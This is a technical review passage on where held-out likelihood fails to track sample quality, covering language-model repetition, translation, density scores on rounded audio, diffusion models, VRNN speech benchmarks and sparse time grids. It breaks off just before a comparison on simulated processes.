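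In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that plain sampling from language models usually produces incoherent text, while greedy decoding and beam search often get stuck in loops. They attribute the incoherence to likelihood training, which penalizes noise only weakly. Their alternative adds an approximation of the reverse cross-entropy, which gives extra training weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. With plain sampling, people preferred text from GPT-2 models fine-tuned this way. With a carefully tuned top-p, text from ordinary models was about as good, so changing the decoding rule could remove much of the difference.

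In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the excess error rose from 39% with plain sampling to 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search. The model and its held-out likelihood were the same throughout.

### Repetition

Researchers have studied loops more than any other failure. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer Transformer by maximum likelihood and had it continue real passages using greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

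"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" attributes the repetition to the training objective. Part of its evidence comes from real prefixes, where the model's own errors cannot have built up. The model's most probable next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 tokens 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next token. But a perfect model could show the same gap. The on/off machine's most probable next reading always repeats the current one, while its actual next reading does so only 90% of the time. The experiments that changed the training and kept the decoding fixed are more convincing. The paper's "unlikelihood" loss lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and it reduced repetition under greedy decoding and beam search while perplexity stayed about the same.

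Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetitive output to repetition in the training data. They sorted each of five text collections by how often pairs of words recur within a passage, cut each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition under greedy decoding, which amplified it more than tenfold. The same pattern held when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Repeated word pairs made up 48% of its output before fine-tuning, 15% after training on instructions with little repetition (5.5%), and 54% after training on Wikipedia-based instructions with more (10.3%).

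These explanations are fairly consistent with each other. People repeat themselves in writing for good reasons, so a model learns that repetition is likely. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it repeats whenever repetition is the most likely continuation. Using larger models reduced repetition only up to a point, since Li and colleagues still found a lot of it at 66 billion parameters.

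Repetition became much rarer in models tuned to follow instructions, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. A small model trained on another model's reasoning looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher did so in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have looped at the same rate, so the looping is due to the small model as well as the decoding rule.

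Pipis and colleagues explain one way a model can get stuck in a loop. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the writer takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell which of five possible steps is right gets the best likelihood by giving each of them 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable option, and greedy decoding picks it every time. When they trained small networks on a graph puzzle with these probabilities, the networks looped at low temperature. The divergence at that decision is 0.7 × ln 5, or 1.13 nats, but a decision that comes up once in 1,000 tokens adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the NLL.

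Higher temperatures break the loops but don't correct the underlying error. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, but in the example, sampling at a temperature of 1 would choose the right step only 14% of the time. Pipis and colleagues found that at high temperatures the small models largely stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, which an evaluator checking only for repetition would miss.

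### Likelihood and translation quality

All these comparisons concern one kind of model. Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, tested whether held-out likelihood ranks translation systems in the same order as BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On five translation tasks, they compared autoregressive Transformers with two families of model that generate all the words at once from hidden variables. The hidden variables have a simple Gaussian distribution in one family and a more flexible distribution, defined by a normalizing flow, in the other.

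Within a family, the rankings by likelihood and BLEU score mostly agreed. They matched exactly for the Transformers, and in each hidden-variable family the model with the better likelihood also had the better BLEU score on four of the five tasks. The rankings did not agree across families. The table shows the largest model Lee and colleagues trained in each family, for two of the tasks. Higher is better in every column.

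| Model family | English to German: log-likelihood | English to German: BLEU | English to Romanian: log-likelihood | English to Romanian: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | −1.35 | 29.39 | −1.63 | 33.46 |
| Hidden variables, Gaussian | −1.47 | 17.33 | −2.44 | 28.16 |
| Hidden variables, flow | −1.23 | 18.57 | −1.50 | 27.49 |

The flow models had the best likelihood on all five tasks, and the Transformers had by far the best translations. Likelihood was a reasonable way to choose between a small and a large Transformer but a poor way to choose between a Transformer and a flow model.

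Lee and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of finding a good output under a hidden-variable model may be one reason for the gap. BLEU scores a single output per sentence, which the Transformers found by beam search and the hidden-variable models by one round of refinement. Their likelihood estimates for the hidden-variable models also take the correct length of the translation as given, which gives these models a small advantage over a model that has to predict where the sentence ends.

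Changing the training data reversed the relationship between likelihood and BLEU, even within one model family. When Lee and colleagues replaced the human translations in the training set with a Transformer's, the large Gaussian model's BLEU score on English-to-German translation rose from 17.33 to 25.53, while its log-likelihood on human translations fell from −1.47 to −2.24. A Transformer's likelihood and BLEU had a correlation of 0.93 over the course of ordinary training, but −0.76 when it was trained on the machine translations. The model learned to produce one kind of good translation and gave less probability to the variety that people write.

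### When a more probable answer is a better one

Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures all favor output that the model considers probable. This helps only if probable output is better, and the loops show that it can be much worse. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured how the probability of a whole answer relates to its correctness in current open language models. They tested eight decoding methods on models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, using six sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, medicine and programming. They found that the relationship depends on what one compares.

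Across different questions in the same test, with the model and decoding method fixed, more probable answers were usually more often correct. The relationship was strongest in mathematics, and it depended much more on the test and the model than on the decoding method. The main exception was IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. On IFEval, models that had only been pretrained gave higher probability to wrong answers, while models with further training showed a small positive relationship.

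Adjusting a decoding method's settings nearly always led to more probable answers. But accuracy fell about as often as it rose, with no consistent pattern across models and tests.

Zenn and Geiping compared decoding methods, each at its best setting, with ordinary low-temperature sampling. Many produced answers that were both more probable and more accurate, especially in mathematics. Others produced answers that were more probable but less accurate, and none reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the tests.

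In one experiment, 32 answers were drawn for each question and ranked by probability. The correlation between probability and correctness was positive for about as many questions as it was negative, and its average was near zero on every test except mathematics.

The first and last of these results probably differ because some questions are harder than others. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both probable and correct, and hard questions tend to get answers that are neither. This produces a correlation between probability and correctness across a test, even if the more probable of two answers to the same question is no more likely to be right. Probability helps someone choose one of 32 answers to a question only if it distinguishes right from wrong answers to that question. When Zenn and Geiping combined several answers by vote, counting each answer once mostly worked better than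 weighting the votes by probability.

Probability was a better indicator of correctness where the model was already accurate. Across tests and methods, the strength of the relationship between probability and correctness correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for models without further training and 0.59 for those with it. A model that learned from its own most probable answers would therefore need to be fairly accurate at the task from the start, or it would tend to reinforce its mistakes.

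## What the score rewards when the values are continuous

Language models give each token a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the log-likelihood of text is never above zero. Models of voltages, sound waves or blood tests usually give each value a probability density instead, and a density has no upper limit. On such data, a held-out score can rise a lot while the samples stay the same.

### Units and spikes

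Density is probability per unit of measurement, so changing the unit changes the score. If a model gives a reading a density of 2 per volt, it gives the same reading a density of 0.002 per millivolt, and the log-likelihood falls by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over 1,000 readings the drop is 6,900 nats, with no change to the model. Two models scored on the same data in the same unit shift by the same amount, so the difference between their scores does not change. But log-likelihoods from papers that scaled their data differently are not comparable.

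The missing upper limit is a more serious problem because it can change the difference between two models' scores. Suppose a meter reads exactly zero 40% of the time, when the equipment it monitors is off. The rest of its readings follow a standard Gaussian, and the meter rounds everything to two decimal places. A model of the meter draws from a narrow Gaussian centered at zero with probability 0.4 and from the standard Gaussian with probability 0.6.

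Making the spike ten times narrower makes it ten times taller, which adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats for every zero in the held-out data. Zeros are 40% of the data, so the average gain is 0.4 × 2.30 = 0.92 nats per value. The other readings lose almost nothing, because the spike already gave them practically no density.

| Standard deviation of the spike | Log-likelihood per value (nats) | Log-likelihood of 1,000 values (nats) |
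|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.87 | 872 |
| 0.0001 | 1.79 | 1,792 |
| 0.00001 | 2.71 | 2,713 |

To two decimal places, every value from any of these spikes is 0.00, so nobody could tell the three models' samples apart.

The leak in the example lowers the score by 0.005 nats per step, and one tenfold narrowing of the spike gains about 180 times as much. A leaky model with the narrower spike would therefore outscore a sound model with the wider one, even though 99.3% of its 1,000-step samples fail. The narrowing would offset a leak of 60% per step, which would ruin most samples at the first value. It would also make up the mixture's entire 4.61-nat loss within five values, on average.

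When data take only certain exact values, a continuous model's likelihood can be arbitrarily high even on held-out data, because a zero in the test set is exactly the same number as a zero in the training set. Theis and colleagues explain that such data, treated as continuous, have an entropy of minus infinity, so the NLL has no lower bound.

In *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech*, Havtorn, Borgholt and colleagues (2022) calculated the highest score that any model with Gaussian outputs could reach on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded English sentences. The test recordings average about 49,367 values each. If the model predicts every value perfectly, its score depends only on the smallest standard deviation that the developer allows. The highest score is 68,307 nats per recording when that minimum is 0.1, 181,979 for 0.01 and 295,651 for 0.001. Each tenfold reduction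 in the minimum adds about 113,670 nats (49,367 × ln 10).

Some published scores on TIMIT are above 68,307, so those models must give many values a standard deviation below 0.1. These high scores are partly deserved, since speech is smooth and a good model can predict the next value closely. But developers also choose different minimum standard deviations. Havtorn and colleagues used 0.01 in their own Gaussian experiments, and an earlier group used 0.001. Smaller minimums tend to make training numerically unstable, so the practical limit on the score depends on computer arithmetic as much as on the data.

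### Adding noise to rounded data

The usual remedy is to spread each recorded value evenly over the interval that it stands for. Theis and colleagues describe this for images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The evaluator adds a random number u between 0 and 1 to each pixel value and scores the model's density q on the noisy result. Let P(x) be the true probability of the recorded image x. Then the average log-likelihood on noisy data satisfies

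Σ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ Σ P(x) log ∫ q(x + u) du = Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Q(x) is the total probability that the model gives to all the noisy versions of x. It is at most 1, so the right-hand side cannot exceed zero, and neither can the score on the left. The score is now a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a proper model of the rounded data, and the rounding step sets the unit.

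For the meter, the noise would run from −0.005 to 0.005. This example uses a flat spike instead of a bell-shaped one to keep the arithmetic simple. A spike as wide as the rounding step gives each noisy zero a density of about 40, or 3.69 nats. If the spike is a tenth as wide, its density is 400, but nine in ten noisy zeros miss it and get only the broad Gaussian's density of about 0.24. The average falls to −0.69 nats per zero. Averaged over all readings, narrowing the spike now lowers the log-likelihood by 1.75 nats per value, whereas without the noise it raised it by 0.92.

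*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* calls added noise standard practice but says that diffusion models get a worse measured likelihood because they train on data with a little Gaussian noise and are then scored on data with uniform noise. Some researchers train a second model to produce better-suited noise, but this extra training stage takes a lot of computation and is hard to get right.

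A developer can also avoid densities altogether. Havtorn and colleagues had each model assign a probability to each of the 65,536 levels in a 16-bit recording, equal to the area under a smooth curve between that level's edges. If a series has exact zeros but no rounding step, the model can give zero its own probability and use a density only for the other values.

### Fine detail and visible quality in diffusion models

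Adding noise limits the score, but most of the score still depends on how precisely the model predicts individual values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and belongs to one of ten categories. Knowing the category can improve the score by at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per value. Slightly better predictions of each pixel's exact brightness can improve it by hundreds of times as much.

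Diffusion models make it possible to separate coarse structure from fine detail, because they work at many noise levels. Early in generation, when the image is mostly noise, the model determines the layout and main shapes. Near the end, it determines exact pixel values. The likelihood bound is a weighted sum of the denoising errors at all noise levels. Training for likelihood uses the bound's fixed weights, while developers who care more about appearance give high noise levels more weight. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* describes likelihood as sensitive to exact pixel values, and the usual image-quality metrics, such as FID, as sensitive to coarse patterns.

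Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, tested this by joining EDM, an existing model built for image quality, with VDM, an existing model built for likelihood, without retraining either. Generation starts with EDM and switches to VDM once the noise falls below a chosen level. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, a larger and more varied set of images of the same size. Lower is better in every column.

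| Part of the noise range given to VDM | CIFAR-10: NLL (bits per value) | CIFAR-10: FID | ImageNet32: NLL (bits per value) | ImageNet32: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (EDM only) | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| Lowest 10% | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| Lowest 30% | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| Lowest 50% | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| Lowest 70% | 2.63 | 6.86 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| All (VDM only) | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

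On CIFAR-10, EDM alone has a likelihood 0.57 bits per value worse than VDM's, or about 1,750 bits per image. Using VDM for only the lowest tenth of the noise range, and EDM for the rest, removes two thirds of that difference and barely changes FID. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual in these models, the noise at the switching point has a standard deviation of about 0.004, half the gap between neighboring brightness levels. Most of the likelihood difference between the two models is therefore in detail too fine to see.

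The rest of the table shows the opposite effect. Between the 30% row and the bottom row, FID on CIFAR-10 rises from 2.01 to 9.37 while the NLL changes by 0.01 bits. Someone who looked only at likelihood would consider these models equivalent.

A merged model did about as well as the better of its two parts on each measure, or slightly better, so the trade-off is not inevitable but comes from training one network with one set of weights. Esfandiari and colleagues had to find the switching point by trial and error, and the best one differed between the two datasets. The experiment covered only images. Audio waveforms and sensor readings also have fine numerical detail, so something similar may well happen with them, but people may hear low-level hiss more easily than they see slight changes in brightness.

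Lowering a diffusion model's training loss doesn't reliably improve its images either. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same network from different starting points and averaged their predictions at every denoising step. In theory, averaging more networks can only lower the expected loss, and in practice it generally improved the loss and the likelihood. With five networks on CIFAR-10, the loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but FID got worse, from an average of 4.79 for single networks to 4.98. On photographs of faces, averaging four networks improved FID slightly over the typical single network (23.44 against 24.20) but not over the best one (21.7). Averaging helped FID more when the networks were undertrained, and could harm it when they were strong.

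### The VRNN and values within a step

The models in these image experiments all used the same data in the same format. Comparisons of speech models have often lacked this consistency, and the VRNN is the best-known case.

The recordings have 16,000 values a second. Chung and colleagues grouped them into steps of 200 values and compared the VRNN with ordinary recurrent networks, which have no random hidden variables. At each step, each model output a separate distribution for each of the 200 values, either a single Gaussian or a mixture of 20. The scores below are average log-likelihoods in nats per test sequence. Blizzard is a collection of speech by one speaker, which Chung and colleagues cut into half-second clips.

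| Model | Blizzard: lower bound | Blizzard: exact or estimated | TIMIT: lower bound | TIMIT: exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Gaussian | – | 3,539 | – | −1,900 |
| Recurrent network, mixture | – | 7,413 | – | 26,643 |
| VRNN, Gaussian | 9,223 | 9,516 | 28,805 | 30,235 |
| VRNN, mixture | 9,107 | 9,392 | 28,982 | 29,604 |

The quality of the samples seemed to match the scores. The recurrent network with Gaussian outputs generated almost pure noise. With mixture outputs it did much better but still produced a lot of high-frequency noise, and the VRNN produced less. Chung and colleagues concluded that speech models needed hidden variables. *Sequential Neural Models with Stochastic Layers* (Fraccaro, Sønderby and colleagues, 2016) reported a much larger gain with a related model, the SRNN, which reached at least 60,550 on TIMIT. The SRNN also drew the 200 values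 in a step from separate Gaussians.

Giving each value a separate distribution puts an ordinary recurrent network at a serious disadvantage. Neighboring values in a speech recording are 1/16,000 of a second apart and usually almost equal. If the network draws 200 values independently around a predicted curve, the result is jagged and sounds like hiss. When the values are Gaussian and each has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, treating them as independent lowers the log-likelihood by −½ ln(1 − 0.99²) = 1.96 nats for every neighboring pair, or 390 nats per step of 200 values.

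The VRNN can avoid much of this penalty because all 200 values depend on the same hidden variable, so they are no longer independent once that variable is averaged out. The recurrent network cannot do this, so the comparison did not show whether hidden variables were useful for anything else.

Lai, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Re-examination of the Role of Latent Variables in Sequence Modeling*, separated the possible explanations. One was that hidden variables help with sequences that are hard to predict. To test this, they kept only one value in every 50 or 200, so that each step had a single value, far in time from the previous one. The recurrent network now did better than the model with hidden variables on all three speech datasets. On TIMIT with one value in 50, the recurrent network scored 20,655 and the model with hidden variables scored 14,469.

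The other explanation was that values within a step are correlated. Lai and colleagues built a recurrent network with no learned hidden variables that first predicts some of the values in a step, then predicts the rest from those. On TIMIT it scored up to 72,067, compared with 69,296 for the model with hidden variables and 32,745 for the ordinary recurrent network. Even when the values to predict first were chosen at random, it scored over 66,000. So using the correlation in a simple way accounts for nearly all of the hidden-variable model's advantage.

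They then removed the restriction, letting both kinds of model predict the values in a step one after another, each given the ones before.

| Model | TIMIT: values in a step independent | TIMIT: values predicted in turn | Blizzard: values in a step independent | Blizzard: values predicted in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32,745 | 117,721 | 7,610 | 22,714 |
| With hidden variables | 69,296 | 109,284 | 15,258 | 22,290 |

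Both models improved greatly, and the ranking reversed. The recurrent network also did better on the other datasets Lai and colleagues tried, which included music and handwriting. But training on TIMIT took 37 hours, compared with about half an hour for the restricted version. A variant that trained in 1.7 hours still scored 101,713.

These scores are densities on rounded audio, so part of the jump may come from very narrow predictions. The study shows that the original comparison could not support the claim about hidden variables. It doesn't show which model would sound better, because it compared likelihoods rather than generated speech.

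### How the ranking changes with the step size

Havtorn and colleagues scored the main types of speech model under the same conditions, using probabilities for the 65,536 levels so that no model could gain from narrow densities. They also varied the number of values per step. WaveNet, a convolutional network, and the LSTM, a recurrent one, have no hidden variables, but the other models do. The STCN combines several layers of hidden variables with WaveNet-style networks. The Clockwork VAE updates its hidden variables at different speeds and, unlike the others, does not take earlier sound values as input when it generates. The scores are in bits per value on TIMIT, where lower is better and "≤" marks an upper bound.

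| Model | 1 value per step | 64 values per step | 256 values per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 10.88 | 13.30 | 14.11 |
| LSTM | 10.97 | 13.34 | 14.20 |
| VRNN | ≤11.09 | ≤12.54 | ≤13.27 |
| SRNN | ≤11.19 | ≤12.42 | ≤13.14 |
| Clockwork VAE, two layers | – | ≤12.17 | ≤12.97 |
| STCN, five layers | ≤11.77 | ≤11.78 | ≤12.52 |

WaveNet is best with one value per step and second to last with 64. The effect Lai and colleagues found probably explains this, since models without hidden variables cannot represent the correlation between the 64 values in a step. With one value per step there is no such correlation, and the advantage of the hidden variables disappears. The margins are much smaller than in the density scores, though. The LSTM and the VRNN are practically tied, since another table in the same paper gives the LSTM 11.11.

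The audio encoding matters as much as the step size. The scores above use μ-law encoding, which spaces the levels more closely for quiet sounds. On the same recordings with evenly spaced levels, WaveNet needs 7.25 bits per value instead of 10.88, and FLAC, an ordinary lossless compression program, needs 8.58. WaveNet therefore beats FLAC when both use the same encoding, but comparing WaveNet's μ-law score with FLAC's score for evenly spaced levels would make WaveNet look much worse.

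Havtorn and colleagues also tried the Clockwork VAE with Gaussian densities, at 200 values per step. It scored at least 41,629, far below the published 60,550 for the SRNN, although it beats the SRNN when both assign probabilities to discrete levels. They suggest that models with direct access to the previous values can use the smoothness of speech to place very high densities on the next one. The Clockwork VAE has to predict through a random hidden variable, which leaves its predictions wider. If so, the density score rewards direct access to the last few values more than a good model of speech.

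The researchers thought the Clockwork VAE's speech sounded better than the VRNN's or the SRNN's, but they describe this as a subjective judgment. None of the models they sampled produced recognizable words without a text to read, not even WaveNet, which had the best likelihood with one value per step.

They also point out that outputs with several peaks can spoil samples. Sound waves are roughly symmetric around zero, so a model may assign equal probability to a rise and a fall. If it then draws neighboring values independently, some will follow the rise and others the fall, and the waveform will be incoherent. Drawing values separately in this way lowers the log-likelihood by up to ln 2 = 0.69 nats per value, which is less than a third of the gain from a tenfold narrower density.

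### Bounds and exact values

Many of these scores are lower bounds on the log-likelihood, such as the ELBO, so they can understate a model's likelihood but not overstate it. The size of the gap differs from model to model, so the scores can rank models in the wrong order.

In the VRNN results, the lower bound and the estimated log-likelihood sometimes rank the mixture and Gaussian versions differently. On TIMIT, the mixture version has the higher lower bound (28,982 to 28,805), but the Gaussian version has the higher estimated log-likelihood (30,235 to 29,604). Chung and colleagues computed the estimates from 40 draws of the hidden variables per recording. The same reversal occurs on their collection of coughs, screams and other human noises. On Blizzard, the Gaussian version scores higher on both measures.

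Such estimates are hard to make accurate for sequences, because every step has its own hidden variable and the draws must be good for all of them at once. Fraccaro and colleagues reported only the ELBO for this reason. Their bound for the SRNN on TIMIT is about twice the VRNN's estimated log-likelihood, so the unreported gap between the bound and the SRNN's log-likelihood probably doesn't matter in that comparison.

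Lower scores are better here, so comparing an upper bound with an exact score settles which model is ahead only when the bound is the lower of the two. With 64 values per step, the VRNN's true score is at most 12.54 bits and WaveNet's is exactly 13.30, so the VRNN is ahead. With one value per step, WaveNet scores exactly 10.88 and the VRNN at most 11.09, so the VRNN's true score could be lower than WaveNet's. In the original TIMIT results, the difference between the bound and the estimate was 1,430 nats per recording, or about 0.04 bits per value. A similar gap here would leave WaveNet ahead, but this VRNN was trained differently, so its gap may not be similar.

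By the inequality above, adding uniform noise also understates the likelihood of a density model compared with a model that assigns probabilities to the rounded values directly. If a model has both hidden variables and added noise, both lower its score.

A lower bound on a log-density can also be arbitrarily high, for the same reasons. If a VRNN with Gaussian outputs can narrow its predictions wherever the recording repeats an exact value, its ELBO will rise along with its likelihood.

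## How a sparse time grid hides what happens between observations

Many series record something that keeps changing between readings, such as a patient's blood pressure or the air temperature. An evaluator can score a model of such a series only on the data's time grid, which is the set of times at which readings were taken. A user may want samples on a much finer grid, and a model that matches the true distribution exactly at the observed times can still produce nonsense between them.

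### What a score at chosen times can test

Suppose the held-out sequences have values at times t₁, …, tₙ. The log-likelihood is then the average of

log q(x_{t₁}, …, x_{tₙ})

and depends on nothing about the model except its joint distribution at those n times. Two processes that agree there get the same score on every sequence, so more test data cannot separate them.

Two processes can agree at every point on a time grid but differ between those points. Adding the wave 5 sin(4πt) to a process observed at times 0, 0.5, 1 and so on doesn't change the readings or their likelihood, because the wave is zero at every multiple of 0.5. Between readings, though, the new process swings up to 5 units above and below the original. The likelihood is also the same for a process that holds each reading constant and then jumps to the next, and for one that joins the readings with straight lines.

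### The fixed-step example

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is a standard model of a quantity that moves randomly but is pulled back toward its average. In this example the average is 0, the variance is 1, and two values a time g apart have correlation e^(−g). Given a value x, the value after a gap g is Gaussian with mean e^(−g) x and variance 1 − e^(−2g).

A model could be exact for observations 0.5 time units apart but apply the same transition at every gap, so that the value after x always has mean 0.607x and variance 0.632. On a grid of spacing 0.5, this model and the true process have the same distribution, so both have an NLL of 1.190 nats per value and no test on samples from that grid could tell them apart.

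At a time spacing of 0.01, the true process typically moves by about 0.14 from one value to the next. The model moves by about 0.89 because its steps are sized for a gap 50 times as long. The sum of a path's squared increments over one time unit measures how rough the path is.

| Spacing of the generated values | True process: squared increments per time unit | Fixed-step model: squared increments per time unit |
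|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 7.87 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 78.7 |

The model's dense samples look like the right process running 50 times too fast. A histogram of the values would not show this, since each value still has mean 0 and variance 1.

### Assumptions that fill the gaps

Statisticians can recover continuous processes from sparse readings because they assume a lot about those processes. *Nonparametric estimation of scalar diffusions based on low frequency data* (Gobet, Hoffmann and Reiß, 2004) studies readings taken at a fixed time gap from a diffusion, a process with a drift (its average direction of movement at each value) and a volatility (the size of its random shocks). Such readings contain information only about the transition from one reading to the next, so an analyst can't read off path properties that would be visible in dense data.

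If the process follows the same rules at all times and its future depends only on its present value, the transition from one observation to the next can still be enough to determine what happens between them. In the fixed-step example, 50 steps of 0.01 must together give a correlation of e^(−0.5), so each step must have a correlation of e^(−0.01). That value is correct, but the fixed-step model violates the assumption used to derive it.

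Recovery from sparse readings takes far more data, though. By Gobet and colleagues' rates, halving the worst-case error in a drift function with one degree of smoothness takes 128 times as many readings at a fixed gap, whereas with dense readings it takes a recording eight times as long. Shortcuts that work on dense data also fail on sparse data. The squared increments of a densely observed diffusion add up to its squared volatility per unit of time, which is 2 in the example, but readings 0.5 apart give 1.57. *Consistent inference for diffusions from low frequency measurements* (2022) concludes that this statistic does not allow valid inference about volatility when the readings are sparse.

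With more than one variable, several systems may satisfy the assumptions and fit the observations. If a wheel turns once per time unit and is photographed every 0.5 units, it advances half a turn between photographs. A wheel that turns three times per unit advances one and a half turns, so its photographs look the same. Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016), in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification*, use the term "system aliasing" for different continuous-time systems that produce the same sampled behavior.

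One extra photograph taken off the grid can distinguish the two wheels. At time 0.3, the slow wheel has made 0.3 turns and the fast one 0.9. But a wheel that turns 11 times per unit has made 3.3 turns, which looks the same as 0.3. Only a photograph at a time whose ratio to the grid spacing is irrational rules out every other speed. Petrica and Popescu (2024), in *Generic local identifiability for ODE inverse problems from discrete observations*, prove a general version for linear systems without noise. If the starting state is known and satisfies a technical condition, a few evenly spaced readings of all the variables plus one extra reading at such a time determine the system completely. Real readings are noisy, so in practice one extra reading would rarely be enough to identify the system.

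Developers can build some of these assumptions into neural networks. In *Neural Stochastic Flows*, Kiyohara, Johns and Li (2025) trained a network to jump across any gap in one step, with layers that leave the value unchanged when the gap is zero. They also added a training loss that penalizes disagreement between one long step and two shorter ones covering the same time. The fixed-step model would fail both tests, because it moves the value even when no time has passed, and its correlation over one time unit is 0.61 in a single step but 0.37 in two. Passing both tests would not show that a model is right, since all of the wheels pass them too.

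### Irregular observation times

Evenly spaced grids are the worst case, but many datasets have irregular observation times. These are usually modeled as a Poisson process, in which observations arrive independently and at random at some average rate. At a rate of 2 per time unit, the average gap is 0.5, but individual gaps vary from almost zero to several units.

Testing the fixed-step model at irregular times immediately reveals its error. Its loss on a Poisson grid is the average of its loss at each gap, weighted by how often that gap occurs. At rate 2, this average is 0.213 nats per observation, which should be easy to notice if a better model is available for comparison.

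A model whose faults are confined to short gaps is much harder to detect. At rate 2, the chance of a gap below 0.01 is 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2%. Suppose the fixed-step model is made exact at every gap longer than 0.01 but still uses the transition for 0.5 at gaps of 0.01 or less. Its squared increments at a spacing of 0.01 are still 78.7 per time unit, but it now loses only 0.037 nats per observation, the same as the fitted on/off model. A sequence covering 30 time units has about 60 observations, with one or two short gaps among them. Generating the same period at a spacing of 0.01 takes 3,000 steps, all of them short gaps.

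| Test grid | True process: NLL | Fixed-step model: NLL | Partly corrected model: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, spacing 0.5 | 1.190 | 1.190 | 1.190 |
| Poisson, rate 2 | 0.919 | 1.132 | 0.956 |
| Poisson, rate 20 | −0.046 | 0.858 | 0.295 |
| Even, spacing 0.01 | −0.542 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

Scoring on denser grids reveals the fault in both models, because short gaps make up more of the average (18% at rate 20). The fixed-step model's NLL still improves from 1.190 to 0.822 as the grid gets denser, because the next value is easier to predict when less time has passed. The fault shows in comparison with the true process, whose NLL improves far more, but outside a simulation that NLL is unknown.

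Random observation times also help identify a process's spectrum, the way its variance divides among slow and fast fluctuations. Srivastava and Sengupta (2010), in *Effect of inter-sample spacing constraint on spectrum estimation with irregular sampling*, explain that evenly spaced readings can leave different spectra indistinguishable at any sampling rate, unless the process has no fluctuations above some known frequency. Poisson sampling is "alias-free" for all spectra, even at a low average rate. For example, the wave 5 sin(4πt) is zero at every point on the even grid, but random times fall at all points of its cycle, so it adds to the variance of the readings.

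Srivastava and Sengupta prove that no random sampling scheme is alias-free for all spectra if readings must be at least some minimum time d apart. Their proof adds one of two kinds of noise to the same process. Both kinds have the same variance and no correlation between values more than d apart, but their correlations differ at shorter gaps. Readings at least d apart therefore have the same covariances whichever noise is added. If the process and both kinds of noise are Gaussian, the likelihoods are identical too.

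Real instruments nearly always have a minimum spacing between readings, and so do the irregular datasets that researchers build from regular ones. *Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) draws random times, moves each to the nearest recorded point of a series recorded every 15 minutes, and removes duplicates. The gaps vary, but none is shorter than 15 minutes, so the data contain no direct evidence about what happens over shorter intervals. Srivastava and Sengupta show that irregular sampling can still work in principle if the process has no fluctuations above some finite frequency. But in their simulations, a commonly used estimator performed poorly once they imposed a minimum spacing.

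All of this treats the observation times as unrelated to the values. In medical records they often are related, since staff tend to measure a patient more often when something seems wrong. Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud (2019), in *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series*, therefore let their model predict the times as well, through an observation rate λ(t) that depends on the model's hidden state. The times then have a log-likelihood of their own:

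ln p(t₁, …, t_N) = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The sum rewards a high rate at the moments when someone took a reading, and the integral penalizes a high rate the rest of the time. A score that includes this likelihood of the observation times is not comparable with one that covers only the observed values.

### The VRNN on sparse and dense grids

The VRNN scored well on speech data with a fixed sampling rate. To use it on irregular data, a developer can give the network the time since the last observation as an extra input. Rubanova and colleagues note that this does not settle how to define a recurrent network's hidden state between observations. The network's behavior at a gap of 0.01 need not be consistent with its behavior at a gap of 0.5.

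In *Continuous Latent Process Flows*, Deng, Brubaker and colleagues (2021) compared a VRNN of this kind with five models that have some form of continuous dynamics. Their own model, the CLPF, first generates a hidden path from a stochastic differential equation, a rule for continuous change with random shocks. A normalizing flow that varies with the hidden path then turns a simple random path into the observed one, so the samples are continuous in time. The earlier CTFP applies a flow directly to Brownian motion, the basic continuous random path, and the latent CTFP adds one hidden variable for the whole sequence. The latent ODE and latent SDE also have continuous hidden paths, but decode the value at each time separately.

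The first comparison used four simulated processes:

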